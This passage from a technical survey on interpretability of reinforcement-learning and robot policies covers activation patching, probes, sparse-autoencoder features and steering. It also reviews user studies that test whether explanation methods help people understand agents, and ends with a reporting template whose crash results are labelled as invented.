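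Liao and Cao then replaced the activations for the previous frame with those from another episode. The policy generates its actions partly at random, so they subtracted the change that appeared even when they copied a run's activations back into itself. With the current frame visible, the remaining change in the action was 0.356 at layer 0, 0.087 at layer 4, 0.045 at layer 6 and 0 at layer 11. The effect was largest at layer 0 even though a linear probe detects almost nothing about the past there, so a failed probe does not prove that information is missing. At layer 11, the probe can still detect the past, but overwriting it does not change the action.

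The past frame already affected the action in normal conditions. Replacing its activations at layer 0 had an effect of 0.356, which rose only to 0.481 when the current frame was blacked out. This does not support the paper's conclusion that the policy uses the past only when it can hardly see the present. The effect declines in deeper layers, which shows that the network stops using these particular activations. By then, it may have copied the relevant information elsewhere.

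### Moving the cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) is an early study of this kind on a reinforcement learning agent, one that looks for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner instead.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. By moving the cheese and inspecting the channels by eye, Mini and colleagues found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was. They replaced the values in these channels with those from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely action changed at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. Over 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese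 was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The walls differed in both conditions, so the gap reflects the location of the cheese.

A broader check gave a weaker result. Averaged over all open squares in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the other maze had its cheese in a random place and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. So most of the change came from something other than the cheese's location. The average may understate the cheese's role, because it includes many squares where the agent has no real choice.

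Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese while the agent was running, to block the perception. The agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese, often behaving as if it were hidden. Adding the difference instead did not make the agent seek the cheese more.

They could also redirect the agent by setting just one of 32,768 activations to 5.5, after which it often headed for the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, its average probability of taking each correct step towards the chosen square was 0.647, or 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.695 per step, the agent has less than a 3% chance of completing a ten-step path without a wrong move, though it can still arrive after straying. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must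 also carry its location.

### Rewriting a plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a quantity further from the input. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. For each square of the board, the researchers trained probes to predict which side the agent would next enter it from and which direction it would next push a box off it, if ever. Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square.

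A probe might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network, so Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the raw board. These did far worse. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the plan they decoded predicted its later actions more accurately.

They then edited the plan. A linear probe has one vector for each possible answer, and adding that vector to the activations pushes them towards that answer. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short way and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way:

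| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, vectors from trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, vectors from trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The five sets of random vectors tested as a control varied widely in their success on the agent's path, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points, so some sets must have worked often. Disturbing the short path is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way, but only the trained vectors did so reliably.

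This is strong evidence that the plan affects behaviour over whole episodes. The evidence that perception affects the plan consists of examples, including levels in which walls appear or disappear during play. Bush and colleagues did not run the blocking test, which would add a wall while holding the plan at its old value.

### Sparse features in robot policies

A probe can only find a quantity that someone has thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* produces its own list of candidates. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains why this is useful: a policy represents more quantities than a layer has activations, so each activation mixes parts of several. The autoencoder learns a set of directions $d_i$ and approximates the activations $x$ as a sum of a few of them, plus a constant:

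$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

For any input, almost all the $f_i(x)$ are 0. Researchers call each direction a feature, but "sparse feature" is clearer because "feature" could also mean a part of the observation rather than a pattern inside the network.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered robot policies in simulation and on a physical arm, using internal directions linked to how fast and which way the robot moves. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, later applied sparse autoencoders to π0.5, a policy with a large backbone that processes images and text and a smaller network, the action expert, that generates movements. One sparse feature in the backbone is active when the gripper is above an object it is about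 to grasp. When Swann and colleagues added this feature's direction to the activations from the tenth step onward, the arm hovered over the object without picking it up. Another feature is active while the arm carries an object to its destination. Adding that feature's direction made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination.

Swann and colleagues tried each edit on three tasks. They report that many sparse features with equally clear meanings had little or no predictable effect, which is another example of the difference between information being present in a network and the network using it.

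Adding a sparse feature shows that it can produce a behaviour, not that the policy normally relies on it. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested reliance by removing sparse features one at a time and running whole tasks. They chose some whose activity changed at key moments in the arm's movement, some with the highest average activity, and some at random. The table shows the average success rates for three of the parts they tested:

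| Part of the network | No edit | Tied to key moments | Most active | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, another robot policy, the timing of a sparse feature's activity predicted its importance better than the amount of activity did. Removing a feature that Jin and colleagues had selected for one task harmed other tasks in the same group about as much, so the feature probably serves movement in general rather than one perception.

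These sparse features may matter even though the backbone tolerates the removal of one, because others may compensate for its loss. In the action expert, removing almost any highly active sparse feature ruins the policy, so the failure doesn't indicate what that feature represents.

Measuring a specific movement is more informative. Jin and colleagues amplified 12 sparse features in the action expert, six on each of two tasks that involve lifting a bowl. At 1.5 times their normal strength, two of the 12 made the robot lift the bowl higher, by 6.1 and 7.2 centimetres, and it still completed every trial. One of these two features had been chosen at random, so the ranking was not needed to find it.

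### Edits that do too much

Overwriting activations can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, so a change in the action may only reflect damage. Jin and colleagues checked for this by replacing OpenVLA's activations with the autoencoder's unedited approximation of them. At layer 16, the approximation captured 99.9% of the variance, yet the success rate fell from 68% to 0%. OpenVLA picks each motor command from 256 fixed levels, so small errors can shift the choice and then build up from step to step. For their main experiments, they therefore kept the original activations and added only the difference that an edit makes to the approximation.

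An edit can also replace so much that the result is almost guaranteed. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a robot policy's activations during one task, then copied them step by step into the same policy while it faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. SmolVLA, a policy that connects its two parts differently, did so in 52.1% of its episodes. Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5's activations encode a path to fixed coordinates rather than an idea of the task. But they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at every position that holds part of the coming movement. Little happens after those layers except the conversion into motor commands, so the test comes close to replaying the old commands. Copying activations from an earlier layer would better test whether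 the policy can adapt a recorded goal to a new scene.

### Labels and outcomes

Researchers choose the labels for internal quantities. Bush and colleagues decided in advance which two aspects of a plan to look for, so their agent may also use aspects they didn't look for. Swann and colleagues judged 95 of 120 sampled sparse features to be interpretable. They also labelled 30 features by hand as either general or memorized from particular training episodes, and trained a classifier on these labels. The classifier labelled about 97% of the sparse features in one version of π0.5's backbone as memorized, but that percentage depends on how the researchers labelled the 30 features.

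Even when methods for scoring a feature's importance agree, an intervention is still needed to test whether the scores reflect the feature's causal effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared several ways of scoring the importance of sparse features in GPT-2 Small, a language model. Three methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but their correlations with the measured size of the effect of changing each feature were at most 0.28.

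Few of these studies follow a perception all the way to the outcome. Kim and Park point out that work on internal features does not measure how an input's contribution carries through to final success. Grant and colleagues come closest. Giving π0.5 an empty instruction cut its success rate on LIBERO's Goal tasks from 90% to 6%, and copying in backbone activations recorded with the correct instruction raised it to 80%. On Object tasks, the empty instruction cut success from 92% to 22%, and the same copying raised it to 70%.

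This single experiment connects an input, an internal signal and success. However, the backbone also processes the camera images, so the copied activations may have restored information about the recorded scene as well as the instruction. Overwriting only the activations for the words would help separate the two.

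## Checking an explanation against known answers and against people

An explanation can be true of an agent without helping the person who reads it. If a car brakes for a red light, a list of 10,000 pixel scores might describe the cause correctly but help nobody. "It braked because a pedestrian was waiting" is easy to follow but wrong. An investigator therefore has to compare an explanation with the agent to find out whether it is true, and give people a task and see how well they do to find out whether it helps.

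### A games console with known workings

For most trained networks, nobody knows the right explanation to check a method's answer against. Maier and colleagues therefore rebuilt a system that engineers understand completely, the Atari 2600 games console. Its processor, 128 bytes of memory and graphics chip all follow documented rules, so an investigator can look up what caused any pixel. They built two versions, and both matched an established emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel across 64 games.

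The idea goes back to Jonas and Kording, who in 2017 applied neuroscientists' standard methods to a closely related microprocessor. The methods produced patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organized. That test could not include gradient methods, because a chip works in discrete steps and so has no gradients to compute.

Maier and colleagues add slopes without changing what the console computes. For example, they write the reading of memory cell $a$ as a sum over all cells, with a weight of 1 for that cell and 0 for the others:

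$$\text{peek}(r,a) = \sum_i \mathbb{1}[i=a]\,r_i = r_a$$

The formula gives the cell's usual content, but it also has a slope with respect to each cell's content. For yes-or-no steps, such as whether the program jumps to another line, the software computes the exact result but takes the slope from a smooth approximation. The game is therefore exact, but the slopes depend partly on the designers' choices.

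Their demonstration uses Space Invaders. Pressing right moves the player's cannon, yet the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole number and a tiny change in the joystick input leaves it in the same column. A correction blends neighbouring columns as if the cannon could move by a fraction of a column. If the cannon fills columns 40 to 42 and moves right by a tenth of a column, column 40 dims to 0.9 and column 43 brightens to 0.1. With this correction, 100% of the gradient falls on the cannon. Tracing a rightward move back to the joystick then gives +35.7 for pressing right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

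The ordinary gradient would suggest that the joystick has no effect on the screen, which anyone can check is false here. But the corrected method had an advantage because its designers knew the right answer and added the blending exactly where the gradient failed. Maier and colleagues have not yet ranked any explanation methods or studied a trained agent, and they do not call the console a benchmark.

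Even a full benchmark of this kind would cover only part of the problem, because the console is the agent's environment. Its known workings can confirm how an action leads to points, but not which pixels the agent's network used to choose that action. Methods that alter an input and compare the results also don't need the slopes. For example, pressing right in an ordinary emulator and comparing two screens is enough to show that the cannon moves.

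*JAXtari* (2026) provides rewritten Atari-style games, so an investigator can change their rules and appearance by editing the source code rather than overwriting the game's memory. This makes it easier to break one correlation at a time, as in the Pong tests that stopped the opponent from following the ball.

### Agents with a known fault

Researchers can build a known answer into the agent itself, most simply by writing its policy by hand. Suppose a hand-written driving policy reads only the left camera. An explanation method fails the test if it attributes any of the braking to the right camera. Conditional Shapley values fail, but marginal Shapley values pass.

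Planting a fact in a trained network is harder. Olson and colleagues wanted a Space Invaders agent with a fault that people could not spot by watching it play. When they hid half the screen from the agent, it stayed in the other half. When they hid the bullets, it spent most of its time under the barriers. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent learned where they were. Finally, the researchers hid the agent's own ship and trained the agent for 160 million steps, until it scored about as well as a normal one.

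In the counterfactual frames that their method generated for this agent, the ship never moved, which is correct because the agent cannot see it. A simpler method, which looks for the most similar recorded frame in which the agent took a different action, sometimes returned a frame with the ship in a different place. The barriers show a weakness of such tests, though, because hiding an object does not guarantee that the agent ignores it. An agent may act on the usual position of an object it never sees.

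### Checks without a known answer

An investigator can test a heat map by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the image and not what the agent learned. Poolpol and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues' finding that saliency methods can be insensitive to a network's weights. A change in the map is only a minimal requirement, because a wrong explanation can also depend on the weights.

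Many methods use random sampling, so the calculation is also worth repeating with new random numbers. Suppose two inputs get credits of 0.25 and 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.07, and a second calculation could easily reverse the order. To learn whether the explanation holds for other agents trained in the same way, the investigator has to train several agents from different random starting weights and repeat the calculation on each.

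The choice of replacement input can change how well a method scores. In Poolpol and colleagues' deletion tests on breast scans, every method scored about as badly as a random ranking when the replacement was an extreme dark value, but the best method was clearly ahead when it was an extreme bright value. The top two methods also swapped places depending on the replacement, though the gaps between them were within the margin of error.

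For a fair comparison, the methods must also explain the same thing. Grad-CAM scored 0.336 when it explained a particular diagnosis, but a worse 0.475 when Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three possible diagnoses. Researchers should likewise compare a map of why a driving agent braked with other maps of why it braked, not with a map of everything that affects its driving.

### Heat maps and reward bars in a strategy game

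Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people with no background in AI. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four areas at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted the target, then saw the agent's choice and, depending on their group, heat maps, reward bars, both or neither.

Reward bars divide an action's Q-value by type of reward, such as damage to enemies or to friends:

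$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

If an attack has bars of +120 for damage to enemies and −30 for damage to friends, its Q-value is 90. The heat maps showed how strongly the objects' properties, such as health, affected each bar.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Across all groups, the reward bars had a clear benefit (p = 0.012), but the heat maps did not (p = 0.086).

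Eight participants noticed that the agent predicted penalties for hitting friendly units even when it attacked enemies, a fault left over from random moves during training. All eight had seen reward bars. Only about half of all participants had, so this would happen by chance about once in 256 times. There is less evidence that heat maps have a distinct advantage. Of the 15 participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen heat maps, and a count of at least 10 would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

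The explanations helped participants describe the agent's aims better but did not necessarily help them predict its next move. Prediction accuracy varied widely between decisions and did not improve over the session. At three decision points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. Participants with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At another point, where the agent's own health was crucial, everyone who had seen only reward bars guessed wrong.

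### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people into four equal groups to test action influence models. Each person watched five short clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. Three groups could ask why the agent did or did not take an action. One of these groups received causal explanations, another received more detailed causal explanations, and the third received lists of relevant variables. The fourth group got no explanation. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They scored 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

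| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The group without explanations did little better than the 8 points they would have earned by answering "I don't know" every time. The causal explanations beat both no explanation (p = 0.006) and the relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not significantly beat either, so the added detail did not help. Part of the benefit may have come from learning how StarCraft II works, because the equations behind the explanations describe the game and not the agent's policy.

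Participants rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the lists of variables. They predicted the agent better but did not report significantly better understanding. None of the four trust ratings differed significantly between the groups.

### Finding the faulty agent

Olson and colleagues showed 60 people two Space Invaders agents, one normal and one that could not see its own ship, and asked which was faulty. Participants watched a video of each agent and made a first choice. They then studied 20 screenshots with explanations, saw a chart of their own answers and chose again. Half of the participants saw generated counterfactual frames, and the other half saw the most similar recorded frames.

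| | Generated frames: before | Generated frames: after | Recorded frames: before | Recorded frames: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the faulty agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| Also identified the fault | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

All 60 participants called the explanations useful, including those who did worse afterwards. One sentence in the article reports a significant improvement with both methods, but the counts show a significant improvement only with the generated frames. The drop from 19 to 14 correct answers with the recorded frames could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

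The generated frames helped even though Huber and colleagues found that fewer than a fifth of such frames made these two agents take the target action. Participants could find the fault because the ship moved in the normal agent's frames and stayed still in the faulty agent's. Olson and colleagues had also used a different training setting for the faulty agent to make the changes in its frames more visible. An investigator explaining an unknown agent would not know that it needed a different setting.

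Huber and colleagues tested both generators in a user study with a control group that saw no counterfactuals. Participants studied three Pac-Man agents, each with its own goal, and chose the objects that mattered most to each agent. The average score out of 3 was 0.80 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' frames and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. The difference between 0.80 and 1.65 was statistically significant (p = 0.001).

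However, the groups may not have been fully comparable. Each began with 30 people, but the researchers excluded anyone who never looked at the counterfactuals, gave nonsensical answers or finished much too fast. This left 23 people in the GANterfactual-RL group and all 30 in the group without counterfactuals, where the first criterion could not apply. The 23 may therefore have been more careful on average than the 30.

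Their better understanding did not help them choose which agent should play on their behalf to score more points or survive longer. A one-sided test for higher satisfaction than in the group without counterfactuals gave p = 0.996, which suggests that they were less satisfied.

### Reachable counterfactuals and semifactuals

In a study first reported in *RACCER* (2023), Gajcin compared RACCER's counterfactuals, which the agent can reach, with GANterfactual-RL's in the dragon-shooting task. Of 153 people recruited, 121 passed the attention checks. They studied ten explained states for each of two agents and then predicted each agent's action in ten new ones. Accuracy was 76.19% with RACCER and 70.94% with GANterfactual-RL (p = 0.0185), a difference of about one question in 20. Both groups saw only possible states, so impossible counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL can't explain the difference.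 The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either method helped.

Participants also had to choose the agent that better suited a given preference, such as keeping costs low. They were right 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with GANterfactual-RL, not much better than chance. Gajcin suggests that counterfactuals explain single actions and are less suited to revealing an agent's general preferences. Participants rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but not more trustworthy, reliable or actionable.

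The study of SGRL's semifactuals had 90 participants in three groups. Accuracy was 77.58% and 75.00% with the two versions of SGRL and 68.62% with S-GEN, but the differences were not statistically significant. They were larger than the significant difference in the RACCER study, which had about twice as many people per group, so the result does not rule out a real benefit. Gajcin states in the abstract that users rated the explanations highly, but the chapter reports only that all three methods scored above 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, whose midpoint is 3. SGRL's ratings did not differ significantly from S-GEN's.

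### Recent studies and the choice of task

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked 100 people which of four goals an agent was pursuing, such as surviving or eating dots. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People who saw SARFA's heat maps were right 22.5% of the time, and those who saw a description of the best action were right 28.7% of the time. SARFA's users consistently inferred the wrong goal from the maps. The maps may still have been accurate, because each one explains a single action rather than the agent's overall behaviour.

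In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave an agent feedback and then saw how its behaviour had changed. One group saw the change on the board where they had given the feedback, another on boards chosen to highlight it, and a third on random boards. Overall satisfaction was similar across the groups. The first group agreed most strongly that the explanations showed how their feedback had changed the agent, but the second group ended up with the best agents and was the most willing to let the agent act for them.

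The user study of CausalXRL by Zhang and colleagues relies mainly on ratings. Participants gave average scores of 4.63 for understanding, 4.50 for satisfaction and 4.00 to 4.75 for three kinds of trust. These averages are all multiples of one eighth, rounded to two decimals, as they would be with only eight participants. Whatever the sample size, a person can misunderstand the agent and still give high ratings.

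A task can also fail to test whether people understand an explanation. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, gave 30 people a decision tree that imitates a Pac-Man agent and asked which action the tree would choose. Qian and colleagues used the same task with 50 people. One path through such a tree gives action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 is at most 2,305 and feature 2 is at most 6,695. People can follow this path correctly without knowing what any of the features mean.

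The tree may also choose different actions from the agent. One of Qian and Zhao's trees, for the game RoadRunner, chose the same action as its agent in only 54.7% of states, so a person who read the tree perfectly would still mispredict the agent's action in almost half of them.

### Why the measures disagree

| Study | Describing or predicting the agent | Choosing between agents | Satisfaction |
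|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, both explanations against none | Better descriptions, mixed predictions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Madumal and colleagues, causal explanation against none | Better predictions | Not tested | Better on one of four ratings |
| Olson and colleagues, generated frames, before and after | Not tested | Better | All found them useful |
| Huber and colleagues, GANterfactual-RL against none | Better descriptions | No clear difference | No better |
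| Gajcin, RACCER against GANterfactual-RL | Better predictions | No clear difference | Better on three ratings |
| Gajcin, SGRL against S-GEN | No clear difference | Not tested | No clear difference |

Each task requires different knowledge. To predict an agent's next action, a person needs a rule for situations like the current one. To choose an agent for a job, they need to know the agent's general aims, and to find a fault, they need to notice what the agent ignores. People's satisfaction with an explanation depends partly on how easy it is to read, so extra material can make it more informative but less satisfying.

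People can also predict an action correctly with no explanation or with a wrong one. At four of Anderson and colleagues' decision points, at least 75% of the participants who were given no explanation guessed right. If a car brakes for red lights, and a red light and a waiting pedestrian always appear together, a person who thinks the car brakes for pedestrians will predict its braking perfectly. A better test shows a pedestrian at a green light, where the right and wrong explanations lead to different predictions.

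### What to report

A causal explanation should include enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The following table, with invented results, gives that detail for a simulated car that crashed after glare made a red light look green for two seconds.

| What to state | Entry for the crash |
|---|---|
| Question and contrast | Why did the car crash in this episode, compared with the same episode if it had read the light as red? |
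| Units | The image of the traffic light in both cameras together, for the 20 steps with glare |
| Causal graph | The light affects the camera images and the crossing traffic. The images affect the outcome only through the car's actions. The crossing driver does not react to the car. |
| Intervention | Correct the images of the light for 20 steps, leave the light itself unchanged, and let the agent drive to the end of the episode |
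| Replacement input | The same part of the scene, drawn by the simulator without glare |
| Treatment of chance | Restore the simulator's full state and keep the crossing driver's recorded behaviour. Redraw the road's grip in each run, because the crash gave no evidence about it. |
| Number of runs and result | 200 runs of each kind. The car crashed in all 200 with glare and in 21 without it, or 10.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. |
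| Test it could have failed | Make an equally large change to a shop sign instead. If this had also prevented crashes, the light would not have been the explanation. The car still crashed in all 200 runs. |

The report should also identify the exact version of the agent, since another network trained in the same way may respond differently. With these details, another investigator can change one assumption and measure how much the result changes. For example, the crossing driver might have slowed down after seeing the car brake. The investigator can add that reaction to the simulator, repeat the 200 runs without glare and see whether there are fewer than 21 crashes.
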